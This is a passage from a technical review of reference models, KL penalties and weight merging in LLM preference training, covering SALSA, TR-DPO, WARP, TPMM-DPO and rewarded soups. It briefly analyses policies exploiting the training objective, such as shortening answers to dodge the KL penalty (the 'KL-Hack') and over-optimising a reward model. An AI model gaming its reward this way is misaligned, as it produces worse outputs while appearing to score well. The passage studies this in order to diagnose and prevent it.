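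Coefficients from different experiments aren't directly comparable. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, so 0.01 may be weak with one reward model and strong with another. Miao and colleagues searched from 0.0001 to 0.5 for their PPO baseline. Gao and colleagues set the coefficient to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs, and point out that PPO limits how far each update moves from the recent policy, which also slows the drift from the initial one. A fairer test of SALSA would compare it with PPO at several coefficients and plot win rate against each policy's distance from the same SFT model. Otherwise, part of SALSA's advantage could come from moving further from the SFT model than an over-constrained baseline.

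### Answers of zero length

Chegini et al. could not use high KL coefficients with SALSA because the answers shrank towards zero length. They call this shortening the KL-Hack. The training code sums the KL penalty over an answer's tokens, so an empty answer has no penalty, and a policy can lower its loss by writing shorter answers.

This explanation can't be complete, because the same shortcut exists in ordinary PPO. The difference is probably that an ordinary PPO policy starts with no KL penalty on answers of any length, while a SALSA policy starts some distance from its reference and incurs a penalty on every token. If that distance is 0.02 per token, a 300-token answer has a KL of 6, which lowers the reward by 1.2 points at $\beta = 0.2$ and by 0.06 points at $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.2$, stopping early may reduce the penalty by more than a good answer would add to the reward.

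*A Long Way to Go* (2023), which studies why answers get longer during reinforcement learning, supports this explanation. It raised the KL coefficient in ordinary PPO to stop the growth in length, but answers were still longer than the SFT model's in every case.

A correctly calculated KL divergence is not zero for a policy that writes nothing, because the reference almost never ends an answer immediately. If the reference does so once in a million times, a policy that always does so has a divergence of 13.8. The loophole therefore exists only if the penalty leaves out the token that ends the answer, and including that token would close most of it. Starting the policy from the soup would remove the initial pull. A developer who prefers SALSA as published should at least track average answer length and stop if it falls sharply.

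### Missing controls and later tests

Chegini et al. show that the soup earns more reward than either SFT model even before reinforcement learning, but they don't report how often the soup beats the PPO policy. This comparison matters because PPO barely improved on the SFT model. If the soup already wins 52% of comparisons against the SFT model, the reinforcement learning in SALSA may contribute little.

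They also don't report PPO started from the soup, with the soup as its reference. This is the obvious way for most developers to use a better SFT model. It takes the same compute as SALSA, and the KL penalty starts at zero. If it works as well as SALSA, there is no reason to start the policy from a different model.

The closest later test is by Dang and colleagues, who trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B to solve mathematics problems. They fine-tuned each model for ten passes through the data, then averaged the last checkpoint with the one saved after the first pass. Later checkpoints were right more often on a single attempt, but their attempts became so similar that the chance of at least one success in 32 fell. Before any reinforcement learning, the averaged model did better than the last checkpoint on both measures. Reinforcement learning then reached higher accuracy with less data when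 it started from the averaged model than when it started from the last checkpoint or an earlier one.

This suggests that both missing controls would have been strong competitors to SALSA. The evidence is indirect because a program checked the answers instead of a reward model, and the averaged models came from one run instead of two. The models were also small. For reward models, averaging checkpoints from a single run had not helped.

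Companies already start preference training from merged models. Meta did so with Llama 3. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model of that name, describes merging several specialised models and then "polishing" the result with more supervised fine-tuning and preference training, partly to repair faults that the merge introduced. The polishing uses a squared-error penalty towards a reference policy instead of a KL penalty. Neither company's report measures the effect of the averaged reference separately.

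The idea of using a better-placed reference also applies to DPO, which Chegini et al. left for future work. *Pre-DPO* (2025) does this without averaging. It first trains a model with DPO or a similar method, then uses that model as the reference for DPO. An averaged SFT model would be easy to try instead, because a developer can compute its probabilities for the training answers once, before training. DPO also trains on existing answers, so the policy can't avoid the penalty by writing shorter ones. All these methods keep the reference frozen, whereas others keep averaging the policy into it during training.

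## Updating the reference model by averaging during training

DPO over-optimises even though it has no reward model to exploit. This is partly because its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of two answers. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers equal probability. A policy that gives them 40% and 10% has the same loss as one that gives them 4% and 1% and puts the other 95% on answers that were never compared. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this. Preference data cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so infinitely many policies can reach the lowest loss, and some of them favour answers outside the data.

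During DPO the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers usually fall. For the preferred answers this is close to unavoidable. Developers normally train the SFT model on those answers, so they resemble samples from the reference model, and for such samples

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

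which can't be positive. As soon as the policy moves away from the SFT model, the preferred answers become less likely on average. Rafailov and colleagues found that this does no harm at first. The win rate rose as the preferred answers lost probability, and declined only past a certain point. They also found that DPO's loss and its accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no relation to the win rate, so the training metrics give a developer no warning.

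### The case for moving the reference

Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the loss. Their remedy is TR-DPO, named after trust-region methods, which optimise within a limited range of the current point and then move the range. The argument starts from how strongly a model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. Call this lead $\Delta = \log\pi(y_w|x) - \log\pi(y_l|x)$, and write $\Delta_\theta$ for the policy's lead and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's. The argument then turns on

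$$s = \beta\,\big(\Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_\theta\big)$$

which is zero when the policy equals the reference model and becomes negative as the policy learns to favour the preferred answer. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(s)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta_\theta\big]$$

and its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, which measures the curvature of the loss, is

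$$\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(s)\,\nabla^2_\theta s + \sigma(s)\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\nabla_\theta s\,(\nabla_\theta s)^\top\right]$$

At the start of training, $\sigma(s)$ is 0.5 for every pair. It drops to 0.12 at $s=-2$ and 0.018 at $s=-4$. Both terms of the Hessian contain $\sigma(s)$, so the loss flattens as $s$ falls during training. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that this flattening makes it hard to reverse an early drop in the probabilities of the dataset's answers. Copying the policy into the reference model resets $s$ to zero for every pair, which restores the gradient and the curvature.

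A test of the idea used a toy problem from Rafailov and colleagues, in which a very small recurrent network picks a sequence of actions. Of the nine possible sequences, two formed the only preference pair. Over 100 runs, DPO moved some probability to the seven sequences outside the pair. With a moving reference, the preferred sequence gained probability and the other seven lost it.

The curvature account, in which the loss goes flat, is a better explanation of why a run stalls than of why its answers get worse. Lowering $\beta$ also keeps $\sigma(s)$ near 0.5, as Gorbatovski and colleagues note, yet runs with a low $\beta$ drift furthest and over-optimise most.

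A simpler way to see what a moving reference does is to use the formula for the best policy. If training reached its optimum before each update, the first stage would end at $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the second would multiply this by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and after $k$ stages the policy would be

$$\pi_k(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A fixed reference gives the same policy with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with scores of 1 and 0, four stages at $\beta=1$ end with the better answer at 98%, the same as one stage at $\beta=0.25$. In this ideal case, moving the reference only loosens the constraint, as lowering $\beta$ would. Any further benefit has to come from the path training takes, which can matter because real runs stop well short of the optimum.

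### How quickly the SFT model disappears from the reference

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose two ways to move the reference. The soft update blends the policy's weights into it:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

The reference model receives no gradient updates. The hard update copies the policy's weights into it every $\tau$ steps. Both models start from the same weights, so averaging them is usually safe.

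After $n$ soft updates, the original SFT weights make up a share $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the reference, which is about 1% after five updates at $\alpha=0.6$. A single hard update replaces them completely. The later policies in the mixture were also trained starting from the SFT model, so the reference still reflects the SFT model somewhat, but it no longer pulls the policy back to its starting point.

Gorbatovski and colleagues state that they apply the soft update at every optimisation step, but their results suggest that they probably applied it less often. With an update at every step, the weights in the reference would be $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps old on average, which is 9 steps at $\alpha=0.1$ and less than one step at 0.6. With hard updates every $\tau$ steps, the average age is $(\tau-1)/2$, or 7.5 steps at $\tau=16$. Soft updates at $\alpha=0.1$ should therefore behave like hard updates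 at $\tau=16$, but with Llama 3 the hard version scored 26.4% on one benchmark and the soft version scored 17.2%, no better than the 18.2% of plain DPO. They also report that hard updates became unstable when $\tau$ was below 16, yet their best soft settings, applied at every step, would keep the reference far closer to the policy than that.

Popular software does update less often. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used preference-training library describes a TR-DPO option that blends the models once every set number of steps. EasyDeL, another training library, also has a TR-DPO option, which is off by default and uses a mixing weight of 0.9 every 64 steps. If that weight applies to the policy, as in the formula above, two updates cut the SFT model's share to 1%. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a weight of 0.9 made training unstable, so this default weight should be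 tested before use. Developers who copy a value of $\alpha$ from a paper should also copy the update interval.

### Results on summaries, dialogue and general instructions

Gorbatovski and colleagues applied moving references to DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that pushes the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) compares each answer's implied reward with a baseline and weights losses more heavily than equal gains.

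The first tests used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, trained on Reddit summaries and on dialogue about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared 500 answers from each policy with answers from a policy trained by the same method with a fixed reference. The table gives the win rate of the moving reference, averaged over the three model sizes, with a tie counted as half a win. All runs used $\alpha=0.6$ or $\tau=512$.

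| Method | Dialogue, soft (%) | Dialogue, hard (%) | Summaries, soft (%) | Summaries, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.4 | 51.7 | 49.3 | 51.7 |
| IPO | 51.4 | 52.5 | 46.6 | 54.1 |
| KTO | 51.0 | 52.3 | 51.8 | 56.3 |

Over all 18 comparisons, the soft update averaged a 50.3% win rate, which is no improvement. The hard update averaged 53.1% and came out ahead in 15. The paper's headline gains of 8.4, 14.3 and 15 points for DPO, IPO and KTO come from the best case, hard updates on summaries with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Those gains are the share of wins minus the share of losses. With ties counted as half a win, the win rates are 54.2%, 57.2% and 57.5%.

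These gains come from surprisingly few updates. The listed batch size is 128 and the summary dataset has 73,396 pairs, so one pass takes about 573 steps. With $\tau=512$, the reference model is updated only once, 61 steps before the end, when the learning rate has already fallen to about an eighth of its peak. That single update seems unlikely to change the win rate by seven points. Either each step used fewer pairs than the listed settings imply, or part of the gain is variation between training runs.

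The Llama 3 results are stronger. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on example conversations and then on about 61,000 preference pairs. In a second experiment, they started from Meta's instruction-tuned version and built the pairs from its answers. The table shows the win rate, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. Here $\alpha=0.8$ and $\tau=32$, which gives about 14 hard updates per run.

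| Method | Base, fixed (%) | Base, soft (%) | Base, hard (%) | Instruct, fixed (%) | Instruct, soft (%) | Instruct, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The standard errors are under one point, so most of these gains reflect real differences between the policies. On Arena-Hard the gains were smaller, between 1.6 and 5.4 points for the base model, with confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

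The comparison has two weaknesses. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from an earlier paper by Meng and colleagues instead of training those models themselves, and they chose $\alpha$ and $\tau$ by comparing settings on AlpacaEval 2 itself. The first weakness is probably minor. Their mildest soft update scored 17.2% with DPO and 15.1% with IPO, close to the borrowed baselines, which suggests that the two training set-ups match. Choosing settings on AlpacaEval 2 can't account for a gain of ten points either, because DPO scored between 24.3% and 27.7% for every $\tau$ from 16 to 64.

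IPO gained most with the base model, which fits the view that a moving reference mainly loosens the constraint. With a fixed reference, IPO stops pushing the two answers apart once their gap reaches the target. Each update of the reference lets the gap grow by the same amount again. The curvature argument gives less reason to expect a gain for IPO, because only one of the two terms in its Hessian shrinks during training.

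The best settings depend on the model and the method. Pythia 2.8B did best on dialogue with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6 and $\tau$ of 512 or 1,024, but with updates every 64 steps, DPO lost 51% of comparisons and won only 30%. Smaller models may need slower updates because they over-optimise sooner. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the one-billion-parameter model did so almost immediately. KTO was especially sensitive to $\alpha$. On the same dialogue data, it won roughly as often as it lost at $\alpha=0.5$, but lost about 76% of comparisons at 0.3 and 86% at 0.8, so it needs its own search each time.

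Moving references take little extra compute, increasing training time by 3% to 4% for DPO and by up to 7% for KTO. However, unlike a frozen reference, a moving one has to stay in memory throughout training.

### A slow moving average in reinforcement learning

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, use the same idea in reinforcement learning with a reward model, and move the reference much more slowly. The reference is an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, which they update at every step with $\mu=0.01$ (WARP's other two stages merge policies after training):

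$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + \mu\,\theta$$

This is the soft update with a small weight. The SFT model's share is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. The runs lasted 9,000 steps, so for most of training the reference was an average of recent policies.

Suppose the policy moves one unit per step in a fixed direction. After 100 steps it is 100 units from the SFT model and 63 from the moving average. After 1,000 steps it is 1,000 units from the SFT model but only 99 from the moving average. The distance to the moving average settles at about 100 times the distance the policy covers in one step. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves but no longer limits how far it gets from the SFT model.

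Ramé and colleagues trained Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, with several references and penalty coefficients. With the SFT model as a fixed reference, the reward leveled off at about −0.62 with a coefficient of 0.1 and reached about −0.46 with 0.01. With no penalty, the reward rose very fast, but the KL divergence from the SFT model reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, when they stopped the run. The moving-average reference with a coefficient of 0.1 matched the fixed reference with 0.01 while the policy was still near the SFT model, then reached higher rewards.

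Their ablation changed one setting at a time. Halving $\mu$ to 0.005 slowed training and marginally raised the reward at a given KL divergence, and doubling the coefficient to 0.2 had similar effects. This would be expected if both settings control how fast the policy changes. One passage of the paper gives $\mu$ as 0.1, but according to the appendix every run used 0.01, so 0.01 is the value to copy.

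Their second explanation, besides the gradual loosening, is that the moving average may itself be a good model and so a good guide for the policy. In runs with a fixed SFT reference, they also kept a moving average of each policy, and this average earned a reward similar to or higher than the policy's at the same KL divergence.

These rewards come from the same reward model that trained the policies. Ramé and colleagues had no larger reward model to use as a check, and they acknowledge that this one's scores are reliable only near the SFT model. Their side-by-side comparisons with other companies' models are better evidence. On a scale where 0.5 means "slightly better", the policy trained with the moving-average reference scored 0.37 against Mistral 7B, 0.16 against its second version and 0.07 against Mixtral. Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1 scored 0.37, 0.16 and 0.08 against the same models.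 The policy trained with the moving average alone was thus about as good as the existing release. Ramé and colleagues did not run these comparisons for a policy trained with a fixed reference.

### Averaging the policies from successive rounds

Some developers run DPO in rounds. After each round, the current policy writes new answers, a judge ranks them, and the policy becomes the reference for the next round. This hard update passes any errors the policy learned from bad labels into the next reference.

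Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, replace that reference with a weighted average of the policies from all the rounds so far:

$$\theta^* = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}(w)$$

The softmax function keeps the mixing weights positive and makes them sum to one. Fu and Xue freeze the policies and train only $w$, a few numbers, so that the merged model favors the preferred answers in the data. An extra loss term encourages the mixing weights to be even, and without it they collapsed onto a single policy. The merged model is only a reference, and the final product is the policy from the last round.

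The experiments used a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, 12,000 dialogue pairs and three rounds of training, with 10% of the labels deliberately reversed. GPT-4.1-nano compared each policy's answers with those of the SFT model. Ordinary DPO won 56.8% of these comparisons after the first round, 61.5% after the second and 59.7% after the third. Using a plain average of the past policies as the reference raised the third-round figure to 63.7%, and learned mixing weights raised it to 68.4%. On prompts from a different dataset, the third-round win rates were 51.1% for ordinary DPO, 57.2% with the plain average and 58.7% with learned weights.

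Averaging removed the third-round decline, and the learned weights added 4.7 points on the familiar prompts but only 1.5 on the unfamiliar ones. The plain average needs no tuning, while the learned version depends on the strength of the evenness term. Its win rate fell to 63.0% when Fu and Xue dropped the term and to 64.8% when they made it five times as strong.

The third-round win rates under different amounts of label noise are as follows.

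| Labels reversed (%) | DPO in rounds (%) | TPMM-DPO (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.9 | 70.8 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 59.7 | 68.4 | 8.7 |
| 30 | 53.2 | 58.9 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 1.1 |
| 70 | 42.8 | 46.4 | 3.6 |

Fu and Xue present the method as a defence against noise that builds up over the rounds, but the table only partly supports this. The method already leads by 6.9 points with clean labels, where ordinary DPO improves in every round and so has no decline to prevent. With half of the labels reversed, the labels carry no information, and both methods end near 50%. With 70% reversed, most labels are wrong, so the method that learns them less well scores higher.

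They also report scores from UltraRM-13B, a public reward model, which they call the gold reward. The same model ranked the new answers in each round, so a high score shows mainly that the policy learned what UltraRM-13B rewards. The win rates are more trustworthy because GPT-4.1-nano was not used for the labelling. Even so, the evidence comes from one small model and one main dataset.

The plain average also moves away from the SFT model more slowly than repeated soft updates do. The method differed from ordinary DPO from the second round onwards, so the average after the first round must include the SFT model. The SFT model would then make up half of the reference in the second round and a third in the third round, whereas two soft updates at $\alpha=0.6$ would reduce its share to 16%.

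### Keeping several references separate

Methods that use several references without merging them make a useful contrast. Wu and Echarghaoui, whose seven references mostly did better one at a time than together, tested two ways to combine them. The first adds up one DPO loss per reference. The second builds a single reference from all of them:

$$\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_k(y|x)}\right)^{-1}$$

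This formula behaves very differently from an average of model weights. Suppose two references with equal mixing weights give a long answer probabilities of $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-50}$, which are realistic values for a text of about a hundred tokens. The combined probability is $2\times10^{-50}$, so it depends almost entirely on the reference that finds the answer less likely.

Training was also less stable with several references. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with long answers, both ways of combining the references broke down by the fifth batch when Wu and Echarghaoui used the original scheme for choosing mixing weights. On their other dataset, accuracy fell at four or five of ten checks during training for the policies with several references, but at only one or two for a policy with one. They suggest that the separate penalties pull the policy in conflicting directions. A merged reference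 avoids this conflict because it is a single model, but Wu and Echarghaoui's references came from different model families, so they couldn't merge them.

Wu and Echarghaoui conclude more broadly that the choice of reference hardly matters. This is compatible with the large gains from updating the reference during training if a reference's quality matters less than its distance from the policy. All seven of their references stayed fixed during training, so none loosened the constraint as the policy improved. They also judged their policies by ranking accuracy, which had little relation to win rate in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO experiments.

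### Total drift from the SFT model

The main objection to a moving reference is that nothing limits how far the policy drifts from the SFT model. If the policy starts to exploit a flaw in the preference data, the reference picks up the same behavior within a few updates, and the penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning it.

Gorbatovski and colleagues reply that distance from the SFT model isn't harmful in itself. They tested this with Pythia 2.8B on the dialogue task, training policies with a range of $\beta$ values and measuring each policy's KL divergence from the original SFT model. GPT-4 scored the policies' answers to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, level of detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. Near the SFT model, fixed and moving references did equally well. Farther from it, the policies with a fixed reference got worse sooner, while those with a moving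 reference reached a higher peak and scored better at the same KL divergence. The policies with a moving reference also scored better at the same level of answer diversity.

One matched comparison gives the best evidence that a moving reference does more than lower $\beta$. DPO at $\beta=0.01$ and TR-DPO at $\beta=0.03$ ended equally far from the SFT model, but TR-DPO gave higher probabilities to both the preferred and the rejected answers, so less of its probability had moved to answers outside the data. The factor of three between the $\beta$ values happens to match the ideal formula for hard updates, since a run of about 1,256 steps with $\tau=512$ has three stages.

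General ability also held up. On MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the average scores of the Llama 3 models with moving references were within one point of those with fixed references. Results in mathematics were mixed, with scores falling in ten of twelve comparisons on the MATH problem set but rising in nine of twelve on GSM8K. Neither kind of reference protected the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. One automated attack succeeded at least 94% of the time and another every time.

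The reply rests on only one small model, 150 prompts and a single judge, and a policy with a moving reference can still break down. At the loosest setting, $\beta=0.01$ with soft updates, TR-DPO began to repeat words. Gorbatovski and colleagues give evidence that a moving reference increases the safe distance, but not that it removes the limit.

A developer who uses a moving reference has to measure drift from the SFT model separately, because the loss no longer includes it. They can keep a frozen copy of that model and compute the policy's KL divergence from it on a few hundred fixed prompts every hundred steps or so, which takes little compute. A sudden rise in this divergence, or a sharp change in answer length or repetition, is a reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The reference model saved with that checkpoint must be restored too.

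## Merging policies after reinforcement learning

Developers can merge policies that have finished training, as in the last two stages of WARP. Ramé and colleagues train several policies on the same reward model, merge them into one with a higher reward than any of them, and then move it partway back towards the starting model to reduce its KL divergence. Other researchers merge policies trained on different rewards, or blend a finished model with its pre-trained version.

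### Spherical merging

One round of WARP has four steps.

1. Train $M$ policies with reinforcement learning from one starting model, which is the SFT model in the first round. Every run uses the same reward model but takes the prompts in a different order and keeps its own moving-average reference.
2. Merge the policies by spherical interpolation.
3. Interpolate linearly between the merged policy and the starting model.
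4. Keep the result, or use it as the starting model for another round.

Spherical interpolation works on the policies' task vectors, $\delta^1 = \theta^1-\theta_{\text{init}}$ and $\delta^2 = \theta^2-\theta_{\text{init}}$. If $\Omega$ is the angle between them, the merged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{slerp}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^2$$

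where $\lambda=0.5$ counts both policies equally. Ramé and colleagues apply the formula separately to each of Gemma 7B's 28 layers, because the angle differs between layers.

A plain average would multiply the task vectors by $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ instead, which gives a shorter merged vector. If the task vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 3), their plain average is (1.5, 1.5), which has a length of 2.1, so the merged model is closer to the starting model than either policy was. The spherical merge is (2.1, 2.1), which has a length of 3. For two task vectors of equal length, the plain average multiplies that length by $\sqrt{(1+\cos\Omega)/2}$, a reduction of 13% at an angle of 60° and 29% at 90°. Averaging five task vectors at right angles to one another would reduce it by 55%.

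The angles between the task vectors of separate reinforcement learning runs were close to 90°. Ramé and colleagues cite a range of 40° to 80° for supervised fine-tuning, and suspect the angles are larger here because each policy trains on its own answers. The angle between the full weights was almost zero, since fine-tuning changes them so little. Applying the spherical formula to the full weights therefore gave almost the same results as a plain average, so a developer should check whether a merging tool applies it to the full weights or to the task vectors.

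In the experiments, the spherical merge had a higher reward than either policy, peaking at $\lambda=0.5$, and a slightly higher KL divergence. The plain average mostly lowered the KL divergence and raised the reward less.

One possible explanation is that the runs share a small useful change and differ in a large accidental one. Suppose each of two task vectors has a length of 10, with a shared part of length 3 and a private part of length 9.5 that points in a different direction in each run. The angle between the vectors is then about 85°. A plain average keeps the shared part at 3 and cuts the private part to 6.7. The spherical merge scales this average up by 1.35, which brings the shared part to 4.1, more than in either run, and the private part to 9.1, slightly less than in either run. Ramé and colleagues did not separate the two parts, so this remains a guess.

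The choice between the two formulas matters less than it may seem. With two equally weighted policies whose task vectors have the same length and meet at right angles in every layer, the spherical merge is the plain average with its task vector multiplied by 1.41. Ramé and colleagues tested a similar scaling by extending the plain average's task vector up to twice its length. The extended average matched the spherical merge at low KL divergence but fell behind at high KL divergence, where the reward model is least reliable. The gap must come from noise or from layers where the task vectors have different lengths or don't meet at right angles.

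The spherical formula covers only two policies. To merge more, Ramé and colleagues add them one at a time, giving the $M$-th policy a share of $1/M$. The resulting merge is unequal. With three task vectors at right angles, for example, the first two are multiplied by 0.61 and the last by 0.50. Ramé and colleagues call the procedure "certainly" suboptimal, but results varied little across five experiments.

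### Interpolating back towards the starting model

The next step moves the merged policy back towards its starting model:

$$\theta^{\eta} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{slerp}}$$

This is the starting model at $\eta=0$ and the merged policy at $\eta=1$. Intermediate values give models with different balances of reward and KL divergence, and trying each one requires only interpolating the weights and evaluating the resulting model. Ramé and colleagues evaluated six values of $\eta$.

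The method is useful because the KL divergence falls faster than the reward as $\eta$ decreases. If the model's output is roughly linear in its weights, the KL divergence at $\eta$ is at most $\eta$ times its value at $\eta=1$. There is no such guarantee for the reward, but Ramé and colleagues found that it followed a concave curve, so the first part of the move away from the starting model raises the reward more than the last part does. For example, if the merged policy has a KL divergence of 100 and a reward one point above the starting model's, then at $\eta=0.3$ the KL divergence is at most 30, while the policy keeps more than 0.3 points of the gain. The measured KL divergence was almost linear in $\eta$, so most of the benefit came from the reward's concavity.

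An ordinary reinforcement learning run also beats the straight line between the two endpoints, because its reward rises quickly at first and then levels off. Comparing the interpolated models with checkpoints from the original runs is therefore a harder test. With two merged policies, the interpolated models had a higher reward than those checkpoints at the same KL divergence, and merging up to five policies improved the trade-off further. Longer training also helped, even when the desired KL divergence was low, since a smaller $\eta$ brings a long-trained policy back to that level.

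Most of this gain depends on having separate runs. Interpolating a single policy back towards its starting model gave a much smaller improvement. Averaging four checkpoints from one run before interpolating, saved after 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 steps, gave no further improvement.

Interpolating back can also restore some variety. Ramé and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from each model and found that the two answers became more alike as the KL divergence rose. A developer of a creative-writing tool might therefore choose a smaller $\eta$ than the reward alone would suggest.

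### The Gemma 7B experiments

Ramé and colleagues trained two policies in each of five rounds. Training lasted 9,000 steps in the first round, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two, with 128 answers per step. Each new round started from the interpolated model at $\eta=0.3$. Later rounds kept improving the balance between reward and KL divergence, but by less each time.

They then compared the policies side by side with models from Mistral. On the scale used earlier, 0.5 means "slightly better". The last column shows the total number of policy training steps up to that point across all runs.

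| Policy | Against Mistral 7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run with a moving-average reference | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 9,000 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 18,000 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 32,000 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 46,000 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 56,000 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 66,000 |

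The first round gained about 0.06 points over the single run, and the third about 0.10, which is equivalent to one tie in five becoming "slightly better". Progress stopped after the third round, by which point training had taken five times the compute of a single run. All five rounds took more than seven times the compute of a single run, and the policies wrote about 8.4 million answers. Running the two policies of each round in parallel halves the waiting time but doesn't reduce the compute.

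Ramé and colleagues describe the extra compute as "a feature rather than a bug" because it lets developers turn more compute into a better model. To support this claim, we would need to compare WARP with other uses of the same compute, but none of the comparisons trains a single policy for as many steps as WARP used in total. The closest evidence is that runs with a fixed SFT reference stopped improving well before 9,000 steps. This suggests that training one policy for longer would not have achieved the same result, but it doesn't cover longer runs with a moving reference.

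The third-round policy beat Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six standard benchmarks. It scored 66.8% on GSM8K, compared with 55.6% for the released model, and 31.0% on the harder MATH set, compared with 25.6%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored only slightly higher, at 57.6% compared with 56.4%. Since the baseline is a released model and not a single run from the same experiment, part of the difference may come from the reward model, the prompts or the longer training.

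WARP did not remove the bias towards long answers. Answers grew longer as the KL divergence rose, and the third-round policy wrote longer answers than the first-round one at the same KL divergence. If the judges in the side-by-side comparisons also preferred longer answers, part of the gain in the table comes from length. When Ramé and colleagues subtracted 0.0005 from the reward for every unit of length, answers got much shorter. Merging one policy trained with this penalty and one trained without it also reduced the length bias, and gave a better balance of reward and KL divergence than merging two policies trained with the same objective.

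The parameter $\eta$ sets the starting point of each round. When Ramé and colleagues began the second round at $\eta=0.5$ instead of 0.3, the results were better at high KL divergence and worse below about 65. They compare $\eta$ to a learning rate. A small value works better over many rounds, and a larger one suits a developer who can run only one or two.

### One policy for each reward

The experiment with the length penalty merged policies that had different objectives. An earlier project with the same lead researcher had made this the whole method. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one policy for each reward and then choose the balance between the rewards by choosing the merging weights:

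$$\theta_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i = 1$$

The usual alternative is to train one policy on a sum of the rewards with fixed weights, so each new balance needs another training run. Covering every balance in steps of 0.1 in the reward weights takes 11 runs with two rewards and 286 with four. Rewarded soups need one run per reward, so two and four runs in these cases, and afterwards any balance takes only an interpolation.

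The method relies on a version of linear mode connectivity for several rewards. For every reward $R_k$, the merged policy must score at least as well as the weighted mean of the separate policies' scores:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \ \ge\ \sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

If one policy scores 1 on completeness and 0 on factual accuracy, and another scores the reverse, their average must score at least 0.5 on both. This condition guarantees only a sensible compromise. Rame and colleagues also make the stronger conjecture that the merged policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy from the same kind of training does better on one reward without doing worse on another. They prove that both conditions hold approximately for quadratic rewards under simplifying assumptions.

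The language experiments used an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model. They used PPO to train low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the frozen model. The tasks were summarising news articles and Reddit posts, answering programming questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. For summaries, one public reward model scored completeness and another scored factual accuracy.

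In these experiments, the merged policies did better than the straight line between the two separate policies, and their curve passed through the result of training on the equal sum of both rewards. For the summaries, Rame and colleagues also trained policies on several weighted sums and measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. Merging was slightly ahead on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186), while training on weighted sums was ahead on news articles (0.340 against 0.367, an area about 7% smaller). Merging came close with two training runs, though it did not always match training on several weighted sums.

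It fell short in a few other cases, some of them outside language:

- When a simulated humanoid learned to walk, with one bold and one cautious reward, training on the equal sum gave a slightly better result than any merged policy.
- For image captions, averaging five policies improved on the starting model on every metric except CIDEr, which the starting model had already trained on.
- In a task of locating objects in pictures, averaging the policies for small, medium and large objects only recovered the starting model's performance, and training on the summed rewards did no better.
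- Prediction ensembles beat weight averages on captions, at twice the compute when the model is run.

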